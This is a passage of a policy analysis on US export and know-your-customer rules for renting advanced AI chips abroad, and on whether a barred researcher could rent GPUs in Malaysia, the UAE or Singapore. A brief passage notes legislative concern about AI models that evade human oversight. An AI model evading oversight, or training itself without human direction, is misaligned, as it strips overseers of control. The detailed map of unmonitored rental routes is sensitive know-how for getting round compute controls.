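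A Chinese company renting servers in Southeast Asia is a foreign customer, so an American provider or its reseller would identify the company and its owners, and would report a large enough training run. But a Chinese company that answered honestly would normally pass the checks and could keep training. If a local company owned the servers, the proposal would not cover them, even if they used American chips. The 2026 remote-access rule addresses this gap by attaching its conditions to the chips.

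Under the proposal, the records a provider must keep on a researcher who moves abroad would depend on the researcher's citizenship. A French researcher who left a country with a ban and rented from an American company would be a foreign customer. The provider would verify the researcher's name and address, keep them for two years and report nothing unless the model was large enough. An American researcher who moved to the same city would still be a US person, so the provider would not have to keep those records. The proposal would not cover either researcher if they rented from a local company that owned its servers.

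### What the checks would cost

BIS estimated that the rule would cost American companies between about $271,000 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because BIS didn't know how many companies sell this kind of service. The low estimate assumed 25 providers, and the high estimate added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the United States, although BIS thought most of them would probably not be affected.

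An identity check would take about 20 minutes of a manager's time and cost $39. The department assumed that each company would open 100 to 1,000 accounts a year that needed a check. The four large providers that dominate the market may open many more. At $39 each, checks on a million new foreign accounts a year would cost one provider $39 million. Automated checks would probably be cheaper.

BIS counted the hours that managers and lawyers would spend collecting, reviewing and sending the training reports. It gave no separate estimate for the software and staff needed to detect large training runs, or for sales lost to foreign competitors. It left out foreign resellers' compliance costs because those would fall on companies abroad. It lacked the data to put a monetary value on the benefits, though it thought the damage from cyber attacks was undoubtedly high.

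### Objections and replies

BIS published replies with the proposal to the 21 comments from 2021, when the plan did not yet cover AI training. Commenters generally supported verifying all prospective customers, and many wanted providers to keep records across a wide range of services. Providers normally asked for an email address and a payment method but had no common standard. Dmitri Alperovitch, a founder of the security company CrowdStrike, had also welcomed Trump's order. According to Route Fifty's *Trump’s last-day order clamps down on foreign access to US-based IaaS* (2021), he said the policy could have helped the government gather more information.

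Some commenters warned that identity checks would fail because skilled attackers know how to avoid them. The department did not answer this directly. It let providers match their checks to their own risks, mainly in response to complaints about cost and rigid requirements. The warning also applies to a domestic ban, since a researcher who breaks the law at home may have reason to hide. A researcher who has moved abroad legally has much less reason to hide, and the provider could identify them correctly and still have no duty to stop the training.

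Others expected the threat of special measures to drive foreign customers to providers based in other countries. BIS replied that it had tried to minimize the cost to American businesses and had drawn on the Treasury Department's procedures for sanctions. Before choosing a special measure, the Secretary would have to consider whether it put American providers at a significant competitive disadvantage. This addresses the commercial worry, but enforcement remains a problem because the identity checks and training reports no longer cover a customer who moves to a foreign provider with its own servers.

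Many commenters wanted exemptions so that providers with good security practices could avoid the compliance costs, while others thought exemptions would defeat the purpose of the order. The department allowed exemptions case by case but rejected a general one for small companies, because even one unregulated provider could give attackers a way in.

The department excluded foreign subsidiaries, agreeing with commenters who argued that including them would go beyond Trump's order. This has a large effect on offshore rental because it leaves out companies incorporated abroad that American providers own and might be able to supervise.

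### After the revocation of Order 14110

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The revocation removed the instructions to require training reports and to extend identity checks to foreign resellers. It also removed the interim condition of 10^26 operations and a minimum cluster size, which left the draft's reporting requirement without a numerical threshold.

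Order 13984 appears to remain in force. A presidential message to the Congress that convened in January 2025 (U.S. House of Representatives, *House Document 119-13*) described the cyber emergency as continuing and listed Order 13984 among the amendments to the original declaration. In June 2025, Trump issued an order (Federal Register, 2025) that changed the declaration again, limiting its sanctions to foreign persons (Jackson, 2025, *Trump Guts Biden-Era Cyber Order, Ends Sanctions for Domestic Hackers*).

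AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed but not final, based on a copy from March 2025. The lack of a final rule doesn't show that the department has given up, because an agency can leave a proposal open for years without withdrawing it. Readers can check the federal regulatory agenda, which normally appears twice a year, to see whether the department still plans to finish the rule.

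The department could probably still require American providers to check the identities of their direct customers, because Trump's Order 13984 calls for those checks. It would also have a reasonable case for including foreign resellers, since the order names them as part of the problem and asks for procedures to verify anyone who leases or subleases the service. The legal basis for requiring training reports is weaker. The draft regulation cites Order 13984 among its legal authorities but not Biden's Order 14110, which might help the department argue that the reports never depended on Biden's order. However, Biden's message to Congress described the reporting requirements as "additional", and Trump's order does not mention AI.

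A president could restore the missing instructions with a new executive order. Using them to enforce a ban within the United States would be harder, because both earlier orders addressed foreign cyber threats and the proposal exempts accounts owned only by US persons. Congress would probably have to give the department a separate power to check American customers and ask about autonomous training.

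## What does the November 2026 US rule on remote access cover?

The 2026 remote-access rule requires a US export license when a data center gives companies from China and certain other countries access to more than about 750 advanced AI chips. The business that supplies or holds the chips must get the license, not the company that rents them.

The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It is an interim final rule, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can enforce it while accepting public comments until January 19, 2027, and may revise it afterwards. The official text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), uses "Super Intelligence" (SI) where older rules use "artificial intelligence" because an executive order changed the government's terminology. The rule is unrelated to the bills to ban superintelligence.

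### Why renting was long thought lawful

US export controls apply to items such as chips, software and technical information. A company may need a license to export an item from the United States, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country. BIS advised in January 2009 that cloud computing capacity fell outside these controls and confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

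BIS restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and widened the controls a year later. The 2023 version required a license for chips going "to or for" any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), a summary from the day of the release, explains that the change was meant to stop such companies from getting chips through their foreign subsidiaries and branches.

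The 2023 wording did not expressly mention a data center that kept the chips and sold their computing power to a Chinese company. Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but they therefore appeared free to rent them elsewhere, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts. Demand moved to neighboring countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips.

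In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a much broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have divided the world into tiers with different licensing terms for chips. It also added a control on the weights of certain advanced models whose developers keep them private. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to National Law Review, the unenforced rule included restrictions on AI models that would have limited cloud services to China. The November 2026 rule formally repeals most of the framework, including the control on model weights.

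In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials review applications to export certain advanced chips to China. The company receiving the chips must have "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access, since a buyer can keep a chip and still let others use its computing power. This requirement applies only to chips sold under those licenses. The Commerce Department also drafted a rule that would have required permits for AI chip exports worldwide, but withdrew it in March 2026.

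### The threshold of 12 million TPP

The new licensing requirement is in section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces. It applies when a supplier knows that advanced chips, or servers containing them, will go to a data center that gives restricted-country companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". The restricted countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. As in the 2024 proposal, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that this will happen, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

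Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP values of the chips in question. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so 64 of them total about 1 million and 1,000 total about 16 million. The total size of the data center does not matter. A site with 50,000 chips could rent 100 of them to a Chinese company and stay far below the threshold if it had no other such customers.

BIS counts chips across "linked" data centers as well as within one building. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes linked data centers as facilities whose network connections let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. If a Chinese company rents 500 H100s at each of two linked sites, it has access to about 16 million TPP and the operator needs a license. It is hard to decide how closely two sites must work together to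 count as one, since most large cloud providers connect their data centers in some way. The law firm expects operators to find the definition hard to apply and advises them to document their method.

Foreign hardware makers cannot avoid the requirement by putting American chips into their own servers. Under the *de minimis* provisions, export rules normally exempt a foreign product if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. Companies cannot rely on that exemption here when they know the chips will serve a prohibited use, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

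The threshold applies to data centers anywhere. Separately, BIS now requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. This requirement applies even if a data center has no Chinese customers, so it affects how many chips anyone can rent in those countries.

### Does BIS count each customer separately?

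Suppose a data center rents 300 H100s to each of three unrelated Chinese companies. Each company has access to about 4.8 million TPP, well below the threshold, but together they have 14.4 million. The data center needs a license only if BIS adds the three together instead of counting each customer separately. In that case, a small renter's access depends on how much computing power the data center's other customers are using.

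The rule doesn't clearly settle whether operators must combine the capacity of separate restricted customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers in one passage to computing power for "an entity" and a few lines later to significant volumes for "companies". Legal summaries of the rule differ in the same way. Katten describes a threshold that applies to "a Restricted Country-headquartered company", and National Law Review also uses the singular. Morrison Foerster and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer write of "companies", while Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) uses "covered entities". These differences may only reflect how each writer chose to summarize, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer addresses the question directly and concludes that the rule leaves it unclear.

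The rule's purpose gives some support to counting each company's chips separately. BIS wants to restrict computing power at a level that can train or run advanced models, and three competitors with 300 chips each cannot train one model on 900 chips unless they cooperate. If they did cooperate, or if two of them were renting for the third, the access would arguably be "for" a single company anyway. Counting all the chips together would also give a large data center a reason to refuse small Chinese customers who pose little risk.

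A combined count has practical advantages. Officials would not have to prove that several customers were working together, and a company could not stay below the threshold by dividing its order among subsidiaries. Law firms' advice also tends to support a combined count. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer tells companies to find a way to measure aggregate TPP across all their customers. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity that serves restricted-country customers from the rest, which treats those customers as a group.

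A cautious operator will probably assume a combined count until BIS explains its intention. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and the method of adding up capacity key issues for public comments, so BIS may clarify them in a revised rule or in guidance. A combined count would still be a crude way to screen for small autonomous loops. It could stop a Chinese company from renting eight GPUs because other companies had already rented 745, whether the company wanted them for an autonomous loop or for weather forecasting.

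### Customers who rent for someone else

The phrase "to or for" extends the rule beyond the company named in the contract. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule can cover capacity rented by an unrestricted customer if that customer is training a model for a restricted-country company, taking part in that company's model training, or providing it with a model.

A Singaporean developer that rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a Chinese retailer is therefore covered, even if the retailer never logs in to the data center. The rule goes further than the identity check in the 2024 proposal, which would have covered only the contracting customer and its owners.

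The rule is harder to apply in the third situation. If the developer trains a model for the general market and 5 percent of its users later turn out to be Chinese companies, the data center operator must decide how much of the developer's capacity counts as being for them. The operator must also find out about those users from the developer, which may regard its client list as confidential. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not give operators the right to this information.

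The law firms also describe the restricted group differently. Jones Day includes entities located in China, or owned or controlled by people there. BIS says the license requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A German company with a Chinese minority shareholder would fall outside BIS's description, although its ownership might prompt further questions.

It is also unclear how the requirement applies to a Chinese citizen who rents privately, since an individual has no headquarters or parent company. This may rarely come up, because 750 H100s at $3 an hour each would cost about $54,000 a day. An individual who could spend that much would probably have a company or investors, and the provider would need to identify them.

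### Chips that are already installed

BIS can require a license even when a chip stays where it is. For example, a data center in Norway might lawfully buy 5,000 H100s for European customers, then agree a year later to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. BIS treats this change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", so the data center needs a license before it provides the service. The duty applies to whoever has the chips at that point, including a second owner who had no part in the original export.

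Under the rule, a data center that was already providing a "significant volume of compute power" to restricted-country companies has until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if it wants to continue. Filing an application by that date is not enough. An operator that continues without a license faces "future export restrictions", which could prevent it from buying more American chips.

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the provision does not expressly define a "significant volume" or explain how the deadline fits with the general ban on unlicensed transactions. The obvious interpretation is that the 12 million TPP threshold applies here too, but an operator slightly below it might want confirmation before February.

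Officials will consider applications case by case and could grant a license with conditions or refuse it, so the rule does not automatically end large-scale rental to Chinese companies. They could ask how much of the training an AI system directs, but BIS's stated concerns are weapons, cyber attacks, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. BIS can also require a license by notifying a company that particular chips present an unacceptable risk of being put to a restricted data center use. That power still depends on the connection to restricted-country companies, so BIS could not use it just because a customer was running an autonomous loop.

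### The exception for recommender systems

The rule requires no license for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose which products an online shop displays or which posts appear in a social media feed. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that they don't pose the same threat to national security. The exception lets Chinese retailers and social media companies keep running their very large recommender systems on rented American chips.

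Legal 500 notes that companies using the exception must submit reports, and that the exception does not apply to systems that include generative models, which produce text, images or other content. An operator must therefore find out what a customer's software is for, which the rest of the rule largely does not require.

That question is hard to answer for an autonomous training loop. Suppose an AI agent designs and runs thousands of experiments to improve the model that ranks products for a Chinese shop. The finished ranking model isn't generative, so it would seem to qualify for the exception. But the agent is probably a language model, and if it runs on the same rented chips, the system as a whole arguably includes a generative model. The answer depends on whether BIS counts the agent as part of the "system". If only the finished model counts, a large loop could train successive ranking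 models without human direction and still qualify.

### What suppliers must ask

Much of the checking begins before the supplier ships the chips. A company that sells servers to a foreign data center must obtain "sufficient information" about how the data center screens its customers, including how it determines whether people or companies in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control those customers. The supplier should keep records of what it learns.

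If the data center cannot or will not answer, BIS treats that as a red flag, a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before the sale. An unresolved red flag creates a presumption that the supplier knew about a prohibited use, so the supplier cannot protect itself by not asking. It must get better information, apply for a license or give up the sale.

Suppliers who ship without a license must also tell the recipient that it needs BIS's permission to change to a restricted use later. According to National Law Review, they must also say that the recipient has to follow the agency's KYC guidance. A data center that starts renting to a large Chinese customer two years later would then find it hard to claim it hadn't been told about the rule.

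These checks are narrower than the identity checks in the 2024 proposal. A provider renting GPUs to a French company mainly needs to know whether that company has a restricted parent or is working for a restricted-country company. If neither is true, the remote-access license requirement does not apply, however many GPUs the company rents.

The 2026 rule covers more providers, however, including a Malaysian company that owns its servers, if those servers contain controlled American chips. Most advanced AI chips count as controlled because US controls also cover many chips made abroad with American technology.

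### The dispute over BIS's authority

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has two arguments for the rule. The first is that export controls have long depended on how a buyer will use an item as well as where it is going. The 2023 controls, for example, required licenses for certain goods when a supplier knew they would go into particular supercomputers. BIS can argue that a data center serving Chinese companies is another restricted use. Its second argument is that the rule fills a gap in the same policy. A Chinese company already needed a license to obtain the chips themselves, so BIS calls the new requirement "a logical extension of existing controls".

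Critics reply that renting out a computer is a service, and that BIS advised for years that its regulations did not cover this service. WilmerHale argues that BIS appears to be claiming wider authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the source of most of its powers. The rule applies even when a Malaysian company provides the service to a Chinese one and no American company takes part.

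BIS's position is strongest for new shipments. When a manufacturer sells chips to a data center built for a Chinese customer, BIS can point to an ordinary export and a known use. Its position is weaker for chips that have been in Norway for a year, because the chips stay in the same building with the same owner and only the customer logging in changes. BIS has to call this change a transfer, and a court might not agree.

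BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over remote access. This complicates its case that it already has that power. WilmerHale infers that officials thought they needed a change in the law. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because an agency may support a bill to remove doubt about a power it believes it already has.

BIS said in its announcement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. No court appears to have ruled on the rule yet.

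### Was large-scale rental already illegal?

BIS defends its new powers and also maintains that renting such chips to Chinese companies has been prohibited since 2023. On this view, a chip exported to Malaysia so that a Chinese company could use it remotely already counted as "for an entity" in China. National Law Review expects this to surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia that had built their business on the opposite assumption.

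The wording can support BIS's interpretation. If a data center orders 2,000 servers under a contract with one Chinese company that will use all of them, it is natural to say the servers are "for" that company. That description fits less well when a general cloud provider buys chips to rent to any customer and a Chinese company later opens an account.

Most other evidence, however, suggests that earlier US controls did not bar remote access. As far as published accounts show, BIS did not withdraw its earlier advice when it issued the 2023 controls. Legal 500 states that US controls did not previously bar data centers from providing remote access to restricted countries. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) also reports that companies from those countries had been able to rent capacity abroad. BIS's text refers to "new restrictions" and gives existing services 90 days to get a license.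 An agency may allow a transition period for practical reasons, but it would be odd to give one to businesses it believed had been breaking the law for three years.

The threshold is also hard to reconcile with BIS's claim, because the 2023 wording had no minimum of 12 million TPP. If that wording already covered every chip whose computing power was for a Chinese company, the new threshold would add little, and a supplier might still need a license to deliver 50 chips for a Chinese renter. BIS could avoid this by reading a similar minimum into the older wording, but it would have to explain that reading. Morrison Foerster describes the agency's statements about past deployments as "significant but contestable".

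The dispute affects what operators do now. A data center that applies for a license by February must tell BIS about a service the agency considers to have been unlawful. It could then face penalties for past conduct, or at least have reason to ask for assurances. Some operators may end the service instead, which would reduce rental to Chinese companies even if a court later rejected BIS's interpretation.

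### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle much of the argument by passing the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS regulate foreign access to controlled items over a network, as well as exports of the items themselves. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026.

The Senate does not appear to have voted on the bill. WilmerHale still described it as "proposed" in mid-November and noted that the outgoing Congress had called it an expansion of BIS's authority. That description supports the argument that BIS lacked the authority before. If the Senate doesn't pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

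The Senate text refers to AI models that evade human oversight, which is the closest the legislation comes to naming autonomous systems. Like the 2024 proposal's list of dangerous capabilities, this wording describes the model rather than how people trained it. A regulator with the new power might restrict unsupervised training on the grounds that it makes evasion more likely, but it would have to make that argument and write a separate rule, because the bill itself would not ban such training.

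The bill is meant to control access by foreign persons, so it also would not give BIS general power over an American laboratory that rents computers abroad.

### Applying the rule to the three cases

The table shows whether the remote-access rule would require a license based on who is renting. It leaves out the separate licenses a supplier may need to ship chips to a particular country.

| Renter | 64 H100s (about 1 million TPP) | 1,000 H100s (about 16 million TPP) |
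|---|---|---|
| American laboratory or employee | no | no |
| Chinese company or its foreign subsidiary | no, if BIS counts customers separately; otherwise it depends on the other renters | yes |
| Singaporean company training a model for a Chinese company | no, if BIS counts customers separately; otherwise it depends on the other renters | yes |
| Researcher who has moved to an unrestricted country and founded a company there | no | no |

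An American employee who stays in California and rents from a Malaysian provider has no connection with a restricted country. The provider should find that out and can then supply the chips without a license under this rule. The number of chips makes no difference. If the provider had 10,000 H100s available, the employee's laboratory could rent all of them and use them to train a frontier successor without human direction. The result would change if the laboratory had a Chinese parent or the employee were secretly working for a Chinese company, because the access would then be for a restricted-country company.

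The rule is an obstacle for the Chinese company renting in Southeast Asia, because above the threshold its provider must obtain a license or stop supplying the service. The company cannot avoid this by renting through a local subsidiary, since BIS looks at the ultimate parent. But the rule applies equally to a model that people train step by step, and a smaller autonomous loop may fall below the threshold. Amazon's fine-tuning system, assuming 64 H200s as before, would have had access to less than a tenth of the threshold amount.

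The rule could incidentally help enforce a domestic Chinese ban on autonomous training. If a Chinese company tried to continue that training in Malaysia, its cloud provider would need a US license once the company used enough chips. BIS would decide the application based on US security and foreign policy, and would have no duty to refuse it just because the training was illegal in China.

In the third case, the outcome depends on where the researcher goes. If a French researcher leaves a country with a ban and founds a company in Malaysia, the company has no restricted parent, so it can rent any number of chips without triggering the remote-access requirement, provided it is not working for a restricted-country company. If the same researcher founds the company in Shanghai, its data center abroad will need a license above the threshold because the company is headquartered in China. A Chinese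 researcher who moves to Malaysia and founds an independent company there would probably be treated like the French one, although the provider might ask more questions about the company's ownership and funding.

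## Could a barred researcher rent in Malaysia, the UAE or Singapore?

A researcher with no ties to China who wanted a few GPUs could probably rent them in Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) or Singapore. All three countries have data centers with advanced American chips, and none appears to prohibit autonomous training. Their governments seem to know little about what customers do with rented chips. The countries differ mainly in who owns the chips and how much the US government can find out about how they are used.

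### What a small rental costs

Karpathy paid about $3 per GPU-hour in January 2026. At that price, eight H100s cost $24 an hour, or about $17,300 for 30 days of nonstop use. This is one customer's price, and rates vary with the chip, provider and contract length. At $2 to $5 per GPU-hour, the same 30 days would cost between $11,500 and $28,800.

Running all month, the eight chips would perform about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, about 14 times what Karpathy's two-day search would use on the same kind of server. Fine-tuning on Amazon's scale, with 64 chips for four weeks, would cost about $130,000. A well-paid engineer could pay for the eight-chip rental from savings, but the 64-chip rental would probably require a company or an investor.

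### Malaysia

Malaysia is one of the world's fastest-growing data center markets, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) reports that the government had approved 117 projects by November 2026, and that 55 of them were operating. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) puts the maximum power demand of all 117 at about 23,500 megawatts. That total is a poor guide to the number of AI chips, because many data centers mainly store files or run websites.

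American cloud companies account for much of the construction. Google, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft are among the main clients of the large Malaysian builders, according to The Business Times. Local companies such as YTL offer colocation, supplying the building and electricity while tenants install their own servers. Newer cloud companies buy GPUs and rent them out, sometimes to Chinese customers.

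It is hard to tell how much Malaysian computing capacity Chinese companies use. Industry and government sources told The Straits Times that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, leases about 90 percent of the capacity in Johor, the state with roughly 60 percent of the country's data centers. But a source familiar with DayOne, a Singapore-based operator, said TikTok had less than 40 percent of that company's bookings and used them for ordinary processors instead of GPUs. The two figures come from unnamed sources and measure different things. ByteDance is evidently a very large tenant, but the 90 percent figure is a poor estimate of its share of AI chips.

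In July 2025 the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) began requiring permits to move advanced American AI chips out of or through Malaysia. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) bases the requirement on a "catch-all" section of the Strategic Trade Act 2010. Anyone who knows or reasonably suspects that the chips will be used for a restricted activity must notify the authorities at least 30 days before moving them.

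The rule is narrower than the announcement suggests. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's briefing *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* (2025), it restricts only activities with some connection to weapons of mass destruction. The firm therefore doubted how much the rule would affect chips going to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work. Permit applicants must also show a re-export license from the country the chips came from, so Malaysia relies partly on American officials' decisions.

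Renting falls outside this rule because the chips stay in Malaysia and the customer downloads only a file of weights. In November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, took a similar view of a company accused of supplying Chinese users. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports him saying that if the company bought GPUs for its own data centers, he could not see which law the government would use to investigate it.

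**The 2026 disclosure plan.** At the same event, on November 12, Johari announced that data centers would have to report how many GPUs they import and how much electricity they use. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) adds that the government wants to know each data center's location, operator and the hyperscalers behind it. Hyperscalers are companies that run very large clouds, such as Amazon and Microsoft.

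Johari later said the duty would apply only to GPUs under US export controls (The Straits Times, *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*, 2026). The Digital Ministry expects to present a data center bill to Parliament in 2027, so operators may have no binding duty until then.

Malaysia's plan to use data center power consumption is better suited to finding smuggled chips than autonomous training. If a company imports 10,000 GPUs and its data center uses hardly any power, inspectors have reason to ask where the chips went. Even this comparison is rough. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts and the newer B200 at 1,000, and that either may draw less in use. Ten megawatts could therefore supply about 14,000 H100s or 10,000 B200s at full rating, before counting cooling and other equipment.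 Eight H100s at full rating would draw about 5.6 kilowatts, far too little to show up in a large facility's total.

Customers' names would be more useful for enforcing a home ban, but the government had few of them. Johari said in November that operators had not yet given the ministry details of their customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Straits Times that operators had never had to disclose such information and that confidentiality agreements bound most of them. He also said a colocation operator may not know who ultimately uses the servers in its building. The ministry now plans to collect customer information continuously. It has concentrated on customers in China and might not be interested in a French or American renter.

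The US license requirement for new American chips applies to Malaysia, and American companies are exempt only if the exporter files monthly reports. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) says BIS will decide applications case by case, considering how effective the destination's export controls are and how well its authorities cooperate.

The license requirement affects how many chips a data center can add, and it has already made investors cautious. A Kuala Lumpur banker told The Straits Times that his institution had put new deals on hold. A Shanghai-based source who had managed a Malaysian project thought up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia might never be built. In the short term, a small renter without Chinese ties could find more chips available, because operators that lose Chinese customers will have idle chips and need new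 renters. In the longer term, American companies will probably own a larger share of the capacity, because they can still import chips without a license.

Malaysia has acted quickly against companies that the United States names. On November 23, 2026, BIS added the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed and six related businesses, three of them in Malaysia, to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. MITI responded by having the country's investment agency tell data centers not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies. Johari had already told operators that they should leave Malaysia if they were unwilling to follow US rules.

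The Malaysian government can therefore persuade data centers to refuse a named customer without waiting for the new law. Another country could ask Malaysia to do the same with a researcher who had violated its ban. But it would need to know the researcher's name, and few countries could pressure Malaysia as much as the United States can. BIS has said it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or lower those countries' export-control status, according to Legal 500.

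### The United Arab Emirates

US officials largely decide who can buy advanced chips in the UAE. The two governments agreed on a framework for AI cooperation in May 2025. In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into a group of countries with better access to American technology, but kept a license requirement for advanced chips. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists the exceptions:

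- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, including their subsidiaries
- the Emirati AI company G42 and its affiliate Core42, for 270 days

The November 2026 rule also requires a license for chips sent to the UAE unless everyone in the transaction has prior approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The list of approved buyers shows which companies can most easily add chips there, but not how many each already has. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle sell cloud services to the public, so an ordinary customer could probably rent from at least one of them.

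G42 and Core42 are in a less secure position because their approval lapses on April 6, 2027, unless BIS acts, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026). To keep it, they must either become "U.S. companies" or apply for an opinion from BIS, which would consider their ability to comply and their past record. If they became U.S. companies, every company on the current list would count as American. This would help the United States enforce a ban of its own in the UAE, but it would help France or Japan much less.

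The approvals also leave unclear whether cloud renters count as "end users" of the chips, all of whom must be on the list under the license exception. Under BIS's old advice on cloud computing, a person who rents computing power receives no export and so would probably not count as an end user. That advice is less reliable now because the November 2026 rule treats some remote customers as relevant to where chips may go. Still, BIS probably doesn't intend to count every cloud customer as an end user, since Microsoft could then hardly offer public cloud services on license-free chips in the UAE.

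It is also unclear what UAE law requires data centers to ask their customers, but the US government's conditions may matter more in practice. According to The Decoder, the US government forced G42 in 2024 to sell its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance, in return for continued access to Nvidia chips and a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. An operator that could lose its access to chips has a strong reason to investigate customers who might be working for a Chinese company, but little reason to ask a European researcher whether a person or a model chooses the next experiment.

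### Singapore

Most of the Nvidia chips billed to customers in Singapore are delivered elsewhere. In one quarter, those customers accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's billings. But products physically delivered to Singapore brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue, a minister told Parliament in February 2025, according to Malay Mail's *Nvidia chips for DeepSeek?* (2025). Large companies and the government use most of the chips delivered there. Even a share that small is a lot of chips, so a customer who wants eight could probably find them.

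A Singaporean provider may also rent out chips in another country. Megaspeed is headquartered in Singapore and has subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand. Aolani, a cloud company founded in Singapore, rents out servers in Malaysia. If the servers are in Malaysia, the renter's name might appear only in records in Singapore, while any report on imported GPUs would go to the Malaysian government.

Singapore's government cooperates with the United States, but Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan said that the country has no legal obligation to enforce export restrictions that another country adopts unilaterally, although it follows internationally agreed ones. By the same reasoning, Singapore might enforce a ban on autonomous training that it had accepted in a treaty, but would have no general duty to enforce one that France had adopted alone.

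Singapore prosecutes people for lying to suppliers. Since February 2025, prosecutors have charged five people and six companies in a case about servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. They allege that Aperia Group companies told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that they would be the end users. The servers then went to Malaysia. Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports that two other companies acquired 917 of the servers, worth more than $100 million, in 41 transactions. Those two companies are due back in court on January 4, 2027.

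The police opened the investigation after an anonymous tip, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*. The alleged false statements were made from November 2023 to February 2025. The Straits Times reported in July 2026 that Aperia's former chief executive and three group companies were contesting all the charges against them.

The alleged offense is fraud against the supplier, not renting out chips or breaking US export law. A researcher who lied to a provider about who was renting, or why, might also commit fraud under local law, even if the training itself was lawful, but one who answered truthfully would not. Identity checks could therefore help the researcher's home country indirectly, by giving the host country an offense of its own to prosecute. This works only if the provider asks a relevant question, and none of the rules described so far requires providers to ask about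 autonomous training.

### Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil and Norway

Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil fall under the same US license requirement for new chips as Malaysia and Singapore. BIS grouped these five countries together because it sees a higher risk that chips sent there will end up in China.

ByteDance was considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s at a data center in Indonesia, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. BIS blacklisted Megaspeed along with its subsidiary in Thailand. There is less public evidence about Brazil's data centers and their customers, so any answer for Brazil is a guess based on the general law.

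Norway is outside the group, and suppliers can send chips there without this license. The 2026 remote-access rule still applies in Norway, but it doesn't limit renters there or elsewhere who have no ties to restricted countries.

The table gives three answers for a researcher with no Chinese ties who wants eight GPUs for a month. "Lawful there" means lawful under the host country's law, so the researcher could still be breaking the law at home.

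| Country | Available? | Lawful there? | Would anyone learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | probably | apparently; the permit rule covers moving chips, not renting them | the provider would know who pays; the government might get customers' names under the planned rules |
| UAE | probably, mainly from American companies | no ban known, but local rules on customers are unclear | the provider would know who pays; US officials could probably ask an American provider |
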